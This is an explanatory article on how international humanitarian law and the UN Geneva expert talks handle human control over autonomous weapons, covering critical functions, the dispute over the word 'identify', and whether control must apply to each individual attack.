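# Which aspects of an attack must be under human control: a difficulty in regulating autonomous weapons

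## Autonomous weapons, attacks and the question of what people must control

An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person activates it, can select and strike a target without further human intervention. Diplomats also call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. Most governments agree that people must keep some control over such weapons, but they disagree about what that control must cover. Part of the difficulty is legal, because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places duties on the people who carry out attacks, and an autonomous weapon leaves some facts of the attack unsettled when the last person acts.

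Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty in force since 1983 that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. The Convention's member states held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Group drafts by consensus, so a single state can block a text. From 2024 it revised a "rolling text", a draft set of elements for an international instrument. The Group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November the Convention's 128 members gave the Group two more years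 to develop an instrument and left its legal form open, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### What makes a weapon autonomous

A weapon's critical functions are selecting a target and engaging it, which means applying force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, used the term in this sense in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting. Some Geneva drafts add identifying the target. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, describes how delegates argued over this addition at length in 2025. A drone that flies and navigates by computer but strikes only targets its operator selects is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still performs the critical functions.

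A weapon also doesn't need artificial intelligence to count as autonomous. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *What are LAWS?*, includes land mines among weapons with autonomous functions, since an armed mine can go off without further human action. Missile-defence systems, armed sentry systems and loitering munitions are more elaborate examples. Loitering munitions, which appeared in the 1980s, are flying weapons with built-in warheads. They circle over an area until an operator gives them a target or their own sensors find one, and then dive onto it. Israel's Harpy is a well-known example. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it detects a radar's emissions and flies into the source without anyone choosing which radar it hits.

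A target profile takes the place of that instruction. It is the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. For the Harpy the pattern is a kind of radar signal; for other weapons it may be a heat signature, a shape in a camera image or the weight of a vehicle on a pressure plate. The weapon compares its sensor readings with the profile, and a match triggers the strike. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) conclude that people can decide to use force much earlier than with other weapons, because the weapon's surroundings help to trigger it, and that they have to base this decision on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the strike.

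A soldier who aims a guided missile at a bridge knows the target and roughly when the missile will arrive. The user of an autonomous weapon, by contrast, neither knows nor chooses the specific target, or the time or place at which the weapon will apply force. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, calls this the core problem. The ICRC repeated the point to governments before the November conference in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

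States have never agreed on a binding definition of autonomous weapons. The Group's report contains a working characterisation, and hours before its adoption the chair put on record how delegations understood it. According to the United Nations transcript, the test is what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its design purpose or primary function. The chair also distinguished between two ways of naming targets in advance. If the people planning an attack determine a particular group of targets, such as one formation that they have identified, they have picked out the targets. If they set only a target profile, which describes a category of objects, and the system determines which objects in that category to strike, the system still counts as autonomous.

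### Attacks, and the duties of the people who carry them out

The rules on targeting apply to "attacks". Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, defines these as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. A battery that shoots down incoming aircraft is therefore attacking, just as a bomber crew is. The definition doesn't specify size, so one attack may consist of a single shot or of many engagements. An engagement is one application of force by a weapon to one target.

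Anyone who carries out an attack has to apply three rules:

- **Distinction** (Articles 48 and 51). Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against the military ones. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, among them attacks that nobody directs at a specific military objective and attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires.
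- **Proportionality** (Article 51, repeated in Article 57). Even against a lawful target, an attack is unlawful if the attacker may expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- **Precautions** (Article 57). Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Where circumstances permit, they must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect.

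All three depend on facts that can change. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military objectives by nature, but an object may also become one through its location, purpose or use, and can later stop being one. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. An attacker's judgement about the bus may be correct in the morning but wrong by the afternoon. Proportionality is at least as sensitive to timing, because it depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes. It also requires someone to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, although the two have no common unit of measurement.

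The United States and Turkey have not joined the Protocol, although customary law binds them to the basic rules of distinction and proportionality. On the day the Group adopted its report, Turkey stated that by accepting the text's mandatory wording it was not conceding that this wording reflected settled customary law.

These duties fall on people and on the states and armed groups for which they act. The December version of the Group's *Rolling text* (2025) places the obligations of IHL "on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". Almost the same sentence appeared in the chair's summary of the 2020 talks, so the principle is old and not very controversial. An autonomous weapon, like a rifle, cannot break the law. If a munition destroys an ambulance, the legal question is what the people who designed, approved, configured and released it did and knew.

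Lawyers disagree about how much those people must do themselves. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac set out two readings of IHL. On the first, the law regulates effects, so armed forces may combine humans and machines however they like as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires people to make certain evaluations, so an attack that hit only lawful targets could still breach it if nobody made the judgement the rule calls for. They concluded that IHL provides no general answer on the type and degree of human involvement it requires. Much of the later argument about control stems from this disagreement. Someone who holds the first reading will ask how reliable the weapon is, while someone who holds the second will want to know who made the judgements and when, however reliable the weapon may be.

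### Direct and indirect control

People can control an autonomous weapon directly while it selects and engages targets, by watching a screen, approving a strike or calling one off. They can also control it indirectly beforehand, through its design, its settings and limits on its use.

Military writers usually describe direct control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to strike it and striking it. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon may find a target but cannot strike until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon strikes by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, no person supervises the weapon or can step in once it is active. The weapon performs its critical functions autonomously in the second and third cases but not the first. A single loitering munition may be able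 to work in more than one of these ways, depending on its settings and whether its radio link holds.

The loop terms leave out indirect control. A naval mine in a closed, well-marked minefield and a munition roaming over a city for a day may both have the human out of the loop, but the people who activated them have limited the results to very different degrees. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of control measures. The first is control over the weapon's parameters of use, such as the type of target, the duration and area of the operation, and fail-safe mechanisms. The second is control over the environment, for instance keeping civilians out of an area while the weapon is active. The third is control through human-machine interaction, meaning supervision and the ability to intervene, and is the only kind that is chiefly direct.

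Some lawyers would go further and treat the software itself as a form of human control. A contributor to the ICRC's law and policy blog, whose posts do not represent the organisation's policy, argues that an autonomous weapon is only a computer running instructions that people wrote. On this account, the commander chooses between a human decision made "live" and a process that humans specified earlier, so nobody hands a decision to a machine. Either option may meet a duty under IHL if the weapon performs well enough. The argument is a useful corrective to talk of machines that "decide" to kill. It is also very broad, since every weapon that works as its programmers intended would then be under human control, including one that its user released over half a country. A reader of the post objected that people can hardly control what a machine learns after they have programmed it. The contributor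 replied that developers would have to restrict in advance what the weapon could learn.

The December 2025 text drafted in Geneva contains a similar restriction. States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. Under the same list, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" it should contain a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Deactivation by people is direct control and the built-in mechanism is indirect, and because of the "and/or", a state may choose the mechanism alone.

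### What "a human must be in control" leaves open

In the week after the Group adopted its report, Austria told the Convention's members that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. At the same meeting, Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL but said states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Turkey had already declared that the report's references to control do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. All three governments can sign a sentence that requires human control because it leaves three choices open.

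One choice is whether people must control everything the weapon does, including how it flies, navigates and communicates, or only the critical functions that direct force at a target.

Another open question is whether a person must control each engagement, each attack, or an operation made up of many attacks. The organisation Article 36, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, asked for it over "individual attacks", but what this requires depends a good deal on where one attack ends and the next begins.

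The aspects of the attack itself are why someone uses force, how, who or what is harmed, when, and where. A person can decide some of these exactly and leave others to the weapon within limits. The December 2025 text would have states limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. But it gives no figure for any of them, so the limit on duration could be ten minutes or ten days.

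To illustrate these choices, suppose a commander releases twelve loitering munitions over an area of 400 square kilometres, which they may search for four hours. Their target profile is "air-defence radar vehicle", and any munition whose sensors find a match will dive onto it without further human approval. The target is relatively uncontroversial, since the ICRC lists military radars among military objectives by nature.

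At the moment of release the commander knows the purpose of the operation, the type and number of the munitions, the profile, the boundary and the time limit. The commander does not know:

- how many of the twelve munitions will find a match, or which vehicles they will strike;
- whether each object that matches the profile will really be an air-defence radar vehicle;
- at what point in the four hours each strike will come;
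- where in the 400 square kilometres it will land, whether on an empty hillside or beside a block of flats;
- who will be in or near the vehicle at that moment, and whether its crew will by then be trying to surrender.

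## Whether control must cover the whole weapon or only its critical functions

Each of the twelve munitions in the example attacks in nine steps. It leaves its launcher, flies to the area, scans the ground with its sensors and detects a signal. It then compares the signal with the profile, selects one match, starts its dive, steers into the vehicle and detonates its warhead. A rule that requires human control has to specify which of these steps people must control. The table shows what each of three possible rules would cover.

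| Step | What the munition does | Rule covers selecting and engaging | Rule also covers identifying | Rule covers the whole weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | leaves its launcher | no | no | yes |
| Navigate | flies to the area and stays inside it | no | no | yes |
| Search | sweeps the ground with its sensors | no | no | yes |
| Detect | registers a signal | no | no | yes |
| Identify | compares the signal with the profile | no | yes | yes |
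| Select | singles out one match to strike | yes | yes | yes |
| Engage | starts its dive | yes | yes | yes |
| Guide | steers into the target | yes, as part of engaging | yes, as part of engaging | yes |
| Detonate | sets off the warhead | yes, as part of engaging | yes, as part of engaging | yes |

Even the widest rule doesn't require someone to hold a joystick throughout, because people can control launch or navigation indirectly.

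The division into nine steps is only a convention, and armed forces often use a different one: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) suggest using that sequence to state which parts of an attack a weapon carries out autonomously, instead of calling the whole weapon autonomous or not. They point out that "find" alone may include gathering intelligence, analysing it and flagging objects as hostile, and that software may do any of these without the others. They worry much less about a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified than about one that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person.

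### The case for the critical functions alone

Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, argues that selecting and engaging targets are the functions that most directly lead to violence. He says software could handle a drone's take-off, landing, navigation and manoeuvres without raising serious ethical concerns, and the drone's violence could remain under meaningful human control as long as people performed the critical functions. The legal rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions also support this focus on critical functions, because they concern what an attack hits and whom it harms, which an autopilot does not determine by keeping a drone level in a crosswind.

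A wider rule would also cover many ordinary weapons. Cruise missiles navigate by computer and homing torpedoes steer themselves, but few people think either needs a new treaty when a person has chosen the target. Lundgren and Wood find even the usual definition of an autonomous weapon too broad for most purposes, since it covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades, such as anti-radiation missiles. They add that, if read literally, it could cover a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them propaganda.

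Looking at separate functions also prevents a government from escaping regulation by defining autonomy very narrowly. The UK Ministry of Defence once defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It has since softened that definition. Enemark objects to the phrase "fully autonomous" for the same reason, because human control may fall to a morally unacceptable level when software takes over only a few more of a weapon's functions.

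### The case for the whole weapon

Navigation is difficult to set aside because the commander's limits often depend on it. The twelve munitions can stay within their assigned 400 square kilometres only if they can determine their position accurately. An enemy can jam a satellite-navigation signal or spoof it by feeding the receiver a false one. A spoofed munition might search a town outside the boundary even though its target recognition worked perfectly. The commander would then have lost control over where the attack happened because a supposedly non-critical function had failed.

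Much of what determines a strike also happens months or years before launch. If the munitions recognise radar vehicles with a trained image classifier, somebody chose the training pictures, and somebody else decided how close a match must be before the weapon dives. Technicians load the updates and keep the sensors clean. If the training pictures contained hardly any civilian lorries with dish antennas, the munition may strike such a lorry because of a mistake someone made when assembling the pictures.

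Several governments think human control should cover a weapon's development as well as its use. At an online consultation in May 2025, described in Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025), France said that people should exercise control and judgement while developing and programming a weapon, and again when defining the framework for its use. Australia listed design, testing and evaluation among its control measures, and the United Kingdom spoke of human intervention across the weapon's life cycle. At another consultation in January 2026, one delegation asked for effective oversight of development and supply chains, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). Others at that meeting noted that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted every modification to lead to new training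 and technical support for users.

Control during development can supplement control during an attack, but a government may also offer it as a replacement. France and Australia said in May 2025 that IHL does not always require direct control, and Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects and engages a target. Human Rights Watch replied that meaningful control has to come "at the time of attack, not long before", because only then can anyone compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. An engineer who sets a recognition threshold cannot make that comparison for an attack that nobody has planned yet. Austria wanted control in both phases.

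The two cases are more compatible than they look. Nobody has shown that an autopilot needs human control for its own sake, but the second case does establish that people cannot control selection and engagement by attending to those two steps alone. Enemark, who defends the focus on critical functions, counts design among his five indicators of meaningful control. He gives the example of a weapon with a switch that lets the operator hand target selection to the software. Even while the switch is off, Enemark considers the human control less meaningful because the operator could give it away so easily. A sensible rule would therefore aim at control over selection and engagement, and cover other functions as far as they affect those two or the limits a commander has set.

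### The dispute over "identify"

Adding "identify" to a duty to control target selection and engagement gives people more to control, but adding it to a definition of weapons that select and engage targets by themselves narrows the rule. Weapons that do not also identify targets by themselves then fall outside the definition, and people have no duties under the rule for those weapons. The Group's long argument over "identify" was about the definition, so the states that wanted the longer list were asking for an instrument that covered fewer weapons.

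The drafts changed direction twice. The November 2024 version covered weapons that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* endorsed this wording. By May 2025 the chair had cut it to "select and engage". That month he also circulated a background paper on human judgement and control and the critical functions (CCW/GGE.1/2025/CRP.1). It described the functions with examples and included five loitering munitions.

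Israel, South Korea and Singapore wanted the word "identify" restored. The United States supported them, and said that the Group had already agreed in 2019 that identifying targets was an essential characteristic of these weapons. It gave the example of the contact mine, which explodes when touched and has historically been unable to identify anything. Such mines are more than a century old and have their own rules, so the American delegation preferred to exclude them. Loitering munitions and close-in weapon systems, the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles, would still be covered because, in its view, they can generally identify a target.

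Austria read the chair's examples very differently, saying that if the Group added "identify", only one of the five loitering munitions in the background paper would count as an autonomous weapon. Ireland, Brazil, the ICRC and Article 36 also wanted a broad definition. Ireland proposed starting with a broad definition and letting negotiators exclude particular systems later, since a weapon that falls under the definition is not automatically prohibited. Article 36 feared that a narrow definition would cover only very complex, futuristic systems, which might be better candidates for a ban. The ICRC worried about the crudest devices, which are set off by their surroundings and are probably the most indiscriminate.

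The United States and Austria disagreed about whether ordinary loitering munitions identify their targets, most likely because delegations were using "identify" in two senses, as became clear that September. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports how the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University explained this to the Group. Some delegations took identifying to mean developing the target profile in the first place, while others took it to mean recognising something in the surroundings that matches a profile. A Harpy recognises a match whenever it picks up a radar signal. Hardly any weapon develops its own profile, because people write the profiles, so a definition that required this would exclude most of the weapons that worry governments.

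On 5 September 2025, the last day of the session, the chair put forward wording from the ICRC that kept "identify" and explained it in a subparagraph. Some delegations welcomed the compromise and others asked for more time. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper by the chair with the same date, *Additional thoughts from the Chair on the critical functions of LAWS*. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 restored "identify" and added that a weapon still falls under the definition when a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". A few participants in the January consultation doubted that this was enough.

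It settles the worst ambiguity, since a munition can no longer escape regulation because people wrote its target profile. A smaller problem remains with very simple devices. A state could argue that a gun that fires at anything that moves detects its targets without identifying them, and mine law would not obviously cover such a gun. The ICRC had suggested the tidier solution of calling the whole process "selection", because a machine usually identifies and selects targets in a single operation.

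Japan asked whether deciding that a target is a military objective is part of identification or of selection, which neither version resolves. If a machine does both, the decision strictly belongs to neither, because a sensor match shows only that an object resembles the profile, and IHL leaves the judgement of its legal status to people. The United States and Article 36 agreed on little else that day, but both criticised the chair's background paper for wording that suggested the weapon itself would distinguish targets or apply proportionality.

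### Functions spread over several machines

The arguments so far assume one machine that does everything, but armed forces can also divide the work. Suppose that, without any human intervention, an unarmed drone films a road, a computer at headquarters recognises a radar vehicle in the film and chooses it as the target, and a second drone flies to the coordinates and explodes. None of the three machines identifies, selects and engages a target alone, but together they do all three, as a Harpy does.

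Early drafts described an autonomous weapon as "an integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Article 36 warned in early 2025 that readers might take this to mean a single physical unit, although the functions may be spread across several. A delegation made the same point in an unofficial United Nations transcript. This problem worsened the dispute over the word "identify". Australia, for instance, was willing to leave the word out because a separate machine might do the identifying. If the Group had required a weapon to perform all three functions and to be a single unit, a state could have taken a weapon outside the definition by moving the recognition software to another computer.

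In the December 2025 text the chair changed the phrase to "a functionally integrated combination", which made the test how the parts work, regardless of their location. Some delegations found this vague. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript for the afternoon of 31 August 2026, the United States proposed referring to components "whose integrative functions enable the system to" identify, select and engage targets. New Zealand said it could accept various formulations, provided the text made clear that the components "operate together". The next morning delegations debated a proposal from the chair that used those words.

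The wording that replaced "functionally integrated" proved popular, partly because states could read it in different ways. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase had seemed ambiguous and potentially too broad, while South Africa welcomed it because it covered functions that a weapon performs as part of a wider set of systems. States also disagreed about whether to use "to" or "can". Israel wanted components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage, which ties them more closely to that task. Norway, Canada, Belgium and South Africa preferred "can", so that a system would be included based on what it was able to do. The adopted characterisation, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, uses "capable of", which is closer to "can".

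"Operate together" still doesn't specify where a weapon ends. The surveillance drone, the headquarters computer and the strike drone clearly belong to the system. It is less clear whether the navigation satellite does, or the database from which the computer's engineers took their training pictures. NATO's glossary defines a weapon system much more broadly than the Geneva drafts do, including related equipment, services and even personnel. That definition makes sense for logistics, but it would be awkward in a rule about human control because the people who are supposed to control the weapon would be part of it. The Geneva wording avoids this by starting from the three functions and including whatever machines carry them out.

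### Software that recommends targets

The chain's legal status changes if an officer is added to it. The headquarters computer marks likely radar vehicles on a map and ranks them, the officer approves or rejects each one, and a crew fires at the approved ones. This is not an autonomous weapon under any of the Geneva drafts, because a person selects the target and other people engage it. The software may have influenced the choice more than the officer did, but the definition depends only on whether a person intervened.

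The definition also sets no standard for the intervention. The arrangement falls outside it whether the officer approves a target after two seconds or after studying the film for an hour. Enemark thinks the important question is whether control is genuine or illusory, and he would want the officer to have time to check whether the software had labelled the target correctly. The December text's call for states to counter automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, covers only autonomous weapons. It therefore doesn't cover software that falls outside the definition because an officer approves its recommendations, even though the bias may do harm when the officer decides whether to approve them. IHL still binds the officer and the crew.

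Small changes can bring the software back under the definition of an autonomous weapon. If approved targets go straight to a strike drone, and the armed force can switch off the approval step, the combined system can do all three tasks without a person. It should then count as an autonomous weapon even while an officer is approving targets, because the Group's test is what a system can do. The drones also count as autonomous if the officer approves a general description in the morning and leaves them to find matching vehicles all afternoon, because that description is only a target profile.

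In the undated transcript, a delegation also worried about systems in which people identify the possible targets and the machine then selects among them and engages. If the definition requires the machine to identify, select and engage, such a system might fall outside it even though the machine makes the final choice. The December wording helps if a person has only set parameters, but it is less clear about a person who has looked at twenty vehicles and confirmed that each is military.

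The choice between regulating the critical functions and regulating the whole weapon matters most in practice for recommendation software. A rule limited to weapons that perform the critical functions themselves would not cover such software, while a rule about everything that shapes a strike would. Lundgren and Wood propose a way to avoid this choice. Their base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, if they function properly, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". Drafters can then add or replace terms to suit the purpose of a particular rule. Lundgren and Wood recommend stating which functions are autonomous and whether the weapon targets people or objects. A state could therefore write one rule for weapons that select and engage targets, and another for software that is autonomous only in finding them. The method suits national policy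 better than it suits the Group, which needed a single characterisation that every delegation could agree on.

### Duties over the weapon's life

Although the Group defined autonomous weapons by their critical functions, its text also contains duties that begin long before an attack. The December 2025 draft states that its prohibitions and requirements "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of these weapons. It then lists what states should do before deployment and, where applicable, throughout the life cycle:

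- review whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances;
- review later modifications that have a significant impact on identification, selection and engagement, or on the weapon's anticipated effects;
- ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the Group's compromise phrase for control that varies with the circumstances, across the whole life cycle;
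- test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and train its operators and their commanders;
- prevent and reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets.

The chair revised this text in June 2026 and made it the substantive part of the draft report he circulated on 7 July, as he recounted in the United Nations (2026) transcript of the final session's opening. According to the ICRC, the July draft required testing in "realistic and variable" environments and adequately predictable and reliable identification, selection and engagement. In the December text, the chair had deleted a requirement that the weapons' effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion. The July draft restored the four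 qualities and applied them to the weapons' operation and functioning.

These provisions apply throughout the weapon's life but cover only some of its functions. For the loitering munitions, the state should review an update to the library of radar signals because it affects identification. It should also review a larger warhead, which changes the anticipated effects even though the software stays the same. A quieter engine that changes neither identification nor anticipated effects needs no new review under this provision. A change to navigation does need review if it alters the anticipated effects, for example if a new receiver makes the munition more likely to stray over its boundary. This is close to the sensible rule described earlier, which does not cover the autopilot unless it affects what the weapon strikes.

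However, the December list uses "should", which makes these provisions recommendations rather than obligations. At the January consultation, a few participants objected that legal reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations. The wording is particularly odd for reviews, since Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges its parties to review new weapons. The draft says only that its recommendations come "in addition to" existing legal obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record before the Group adopted the report that the set of elements creates no new legal obligations. The December text also leaves each state to judge which modifications have a "significant" impact, so a government that wants a new signal library in service by next week would itself decide whether the library needs a review.

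## Whether control must apply to each individual attack

A rule that specifies which functions people must control must also specify how often they must exercise that control. A commander could approve each strike separately or approve an afternoon of strikes in one decision. The best-known answer is "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase coined in 2013 by Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy. A British minister had just told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, and the organisation wanted the government to explain what that control consisted of. Governments, academics and the artificial intelligence researchers behind a well-known open letter soon took up the phrase, though sometimes without "over individual attacks".

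Those three words tie the phrase to the law. Richard Moyes, the organisation's managing partner, explained how in a background paper for the Geneva expert meeting of April 2016. He started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts, with no grasp of the situation, isn't controlling anything in a substantial sense. His argument about attacks then goes as follows:

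1. IHL addresses people, so the commander who anticipates what a machine will do is the one applying the law, even if the machine runs a process that resembles a legal rule.
2. The rules on targeting require people to judge attacks, and to judge them in the circumstances at the time, because an object is a military objective only if striking it offers an advantage then.
3. A machine therefore may not go on from one attack to the next until a person has judged the next one and has some means of acting on that judgement.
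4. Since one attack may contain several strikes, it needs some boundary in space, time or concept if the law is to work.
5. A weapon that can search a wide area for a long time tempts armed forces to describe more and more strikes as a single attack. The wording of the Protocol stays the same, but one human judgement now covers more ground, more hours and more targets, with less information about each.

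If the idea of an attack becomes broad enough, a commander could approve a large operation because its overall results look acceptable, even though it contains strikes that would be violations if judged separately. Moyes adds that national weapon reviews can't prevent this, because they assess whether armed forces can use a weapon within the rules on attacks, and that test gets easier to pass as the weapon broadens what counts as an attack.

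The third step is the most open to challenge because it assumes that the law requires people to make certain judgements themselves. That is one of the two readings of IHL that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac left open. Someone who thinks the law regulates only effects would let one judgement cover a hundred strikes if their foreseeable results were lawful. The United States came close to this position on 1 September 2026. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), it told the Group that automated measures of control have given effect to human judgements for decades, and that existing law doesn't require a specific determination of legal compliance before each use.

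The fifth step is stronger, because how much one judgement may cover matters on either reading. Moyes wants assessments to become more specific, but doesn't say how many targets or hours are too many for one judgement. He also concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a narrow constraint.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the same meeting, Roff and Moyes try to locate the attack within military organisation. Armed forces distinguish the strategic level, where leaders set the aims of a war, the operational level of campaigns, and the tactical level, where units fight. Roff and Moyes place attacks at the tactical level because it is the lowest at which someone must make a legal judgement. An order from a campaign headquarters to suppress the enemy's air defences would therefore not count as control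 over the attacks that follow from it, however carefully it was drafted. They admit that nobody has defined the limits of an attack in practical terms. How close together the targets must be, and how long the attack may last, remain "open questions to some extent".

### How large an attack is in law

The definition in Additional Protocol I doesn't specify how large an attack is, and neither does the ICRC's 1987 commentary. The commentary equates "attack" with "combat action", which can describe a single rifle shot or an artillery barrage.

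When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, however, it stated that military advantage means the advantage anticipated "from the attack considered as a whole", and not only from isolated parts of it. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia, among others, made similar declarations. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court supports the same reading, since its definition of the war crime of disproportionate attack compares civilian harm with the "overall" military advantage.

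These declarations assume that an attack can have parts, and they let a commander count what one part contributes to the rest as part of its advantage. They don't define how much can count as one attack. A government could not sensibly read them as treating an entire war as one attack, because the Protocol also requires the advantage to be "concrete and direct". The 1987 commentary interprets this as excluding advantages that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term.

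Article 51 of the Protocol also prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. The drafters were thinking of area bombing, in which a crew drops bombs across a city because it contains a barracks, a depot and a railway yard. The rule doesn't define an attack, and precise strikes on each of the three would not break it, but it shows that the drafters distrusted judgements that covered a whole inhabited area.

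### One attack or twelve

The release of the twelve loitering munitions could reasonably count as one attack, since one commander makes one decision, for one purpose, and it is over in four hours. But the vehicles may be fifteen kilometres apart, in different surroundings, and the last strike may come hours after the first. Roff and Moyes had this kind of weapon in mind when they wrote that autonomy could disperse one attack over scattered objects that merely belong to the same class. Calling the release one attack is defensible if the 400 square kilometres are mostly hillside, but much harder to defend if several of the radars stand in a town.

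How many attacks are counted can change the legal result. Suppose a commander expects to find eleven important radars with nobody near them and one old, minor radar beside a house where six civilians live. The commander thinks destroying an important radar could justify at most two civilian deaths, and destroying the minor radar at most one. These figures are only illustrative, since IHL sets no such ratios.

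| What the commander judges | Most deaths the advantage could justify | Deaths expected | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve strikes as one attack | 11 × 2 + 1 = 23 | 6 | yes |
| The eleven important radars | 11 × 2 = 22 | 0 | yes |
| The twelfth strike alone | 1 | 6 | no |

If the operation counts as a single attack, it passes easily, and it would still pass if 23 people lived in the house, because the margin left over from the eleven harmless strikes offsets the harm from the twelfth. As long as the values simply add up, the total must pass if every strike passes separately, but an individual strike can fail even when the total passes.

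The value of an attack isn't always the sum of the values of its individual strikes, which is the reason for looking at the attack as a whole. If friendly aircraft will fly through a gap that only the minor radar watches, destroying the other eleven achieves little unless the twelfth is destroyed too. A person who judged the twelfth strike alone, as the loss of one old radar, would badly undervalue it. The usual historical example is the Allied bombing around Calais in 1944, which had modest local value but great value as a deception before the Normandy landings.

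It is therefore sensible to ask what the operation would lose without the twelfth strike. If it would lose very little, the duty to take precautions gives the same result as a separate proportionality judgement. That duty applies even when the attack as a whole is proportionate. A commander who knows about the house, and can exclude that corner of the search area without losing much militarily, must exclude it whether the strikes legally count as one attack or twelve.

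The case is harder when the commander doesn't know which radar is beside the house. Six expected deaths spread over twelve equally likely sites come to half a death per strike, which is below the ceiling even for the minor radar. A commander who judged each strike separately at the moment of release would therefore approve all twelve, and the family would be in exactly the same danger. Dividing an operation into individual attacks protects people only if each judgement draws on facts about that attack. Somebody who looks at each munition's camera picture before it dives may notice the house, which they could not do by signing twelve forms at noon. Moyes includes accurate information about the context and timely judgement among his elements of meaningful control. The slogan omits both, although the protection depends mostly on them.

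### Engagements, missions, targeting and command

The strictest alternative is to require a judgement on each engagement, which leaves little room to interpret the unit broadly. But if the judgement had to come immediately before the strike, the rule would in effect ban autonomous weapons, because it would put a human in the loop every time. This would apply even to a ship's defences against a salvo of missiles, although Czechia told the Group that a system may need to carry out many engagements within a very short period in that situation. A person who judges each strike separately may also miss the combined effect of many strikes. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia observed in its *Kupreškić* judgement of 2000 that repeated attacks, each in the grey area of legality, may be unlawful in their cumulative effect.

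Staff officers would probably find the mission a more natural unit of control. It has written orders, a start and an end, and the Geneva drafts already refer to "mission parameters" and the "scale of the operation". But whoever writes the orders decides how big the mission is. A mission to suppress air defences can last an afternoon or six weeks, and one approval for a six-week mission would cover the sort of campaign that Roff's account is meant to break up.

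Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how air forces choose targets, objects to the search for a single moment of control. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that the debate focuses on the person operating the weapon, although armed forces distribute control over a long targeting process. NATO's process begins with the commander's objectives, continues through developing targets, matching weapons to them and assigning forces, and ends with the strike and an assessment of its results. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb may never see the target and may know little about it. That pilot does badly on the usual test of meaningful control, but intelligence analysts, lawyers and planners may have spent days studying the target.

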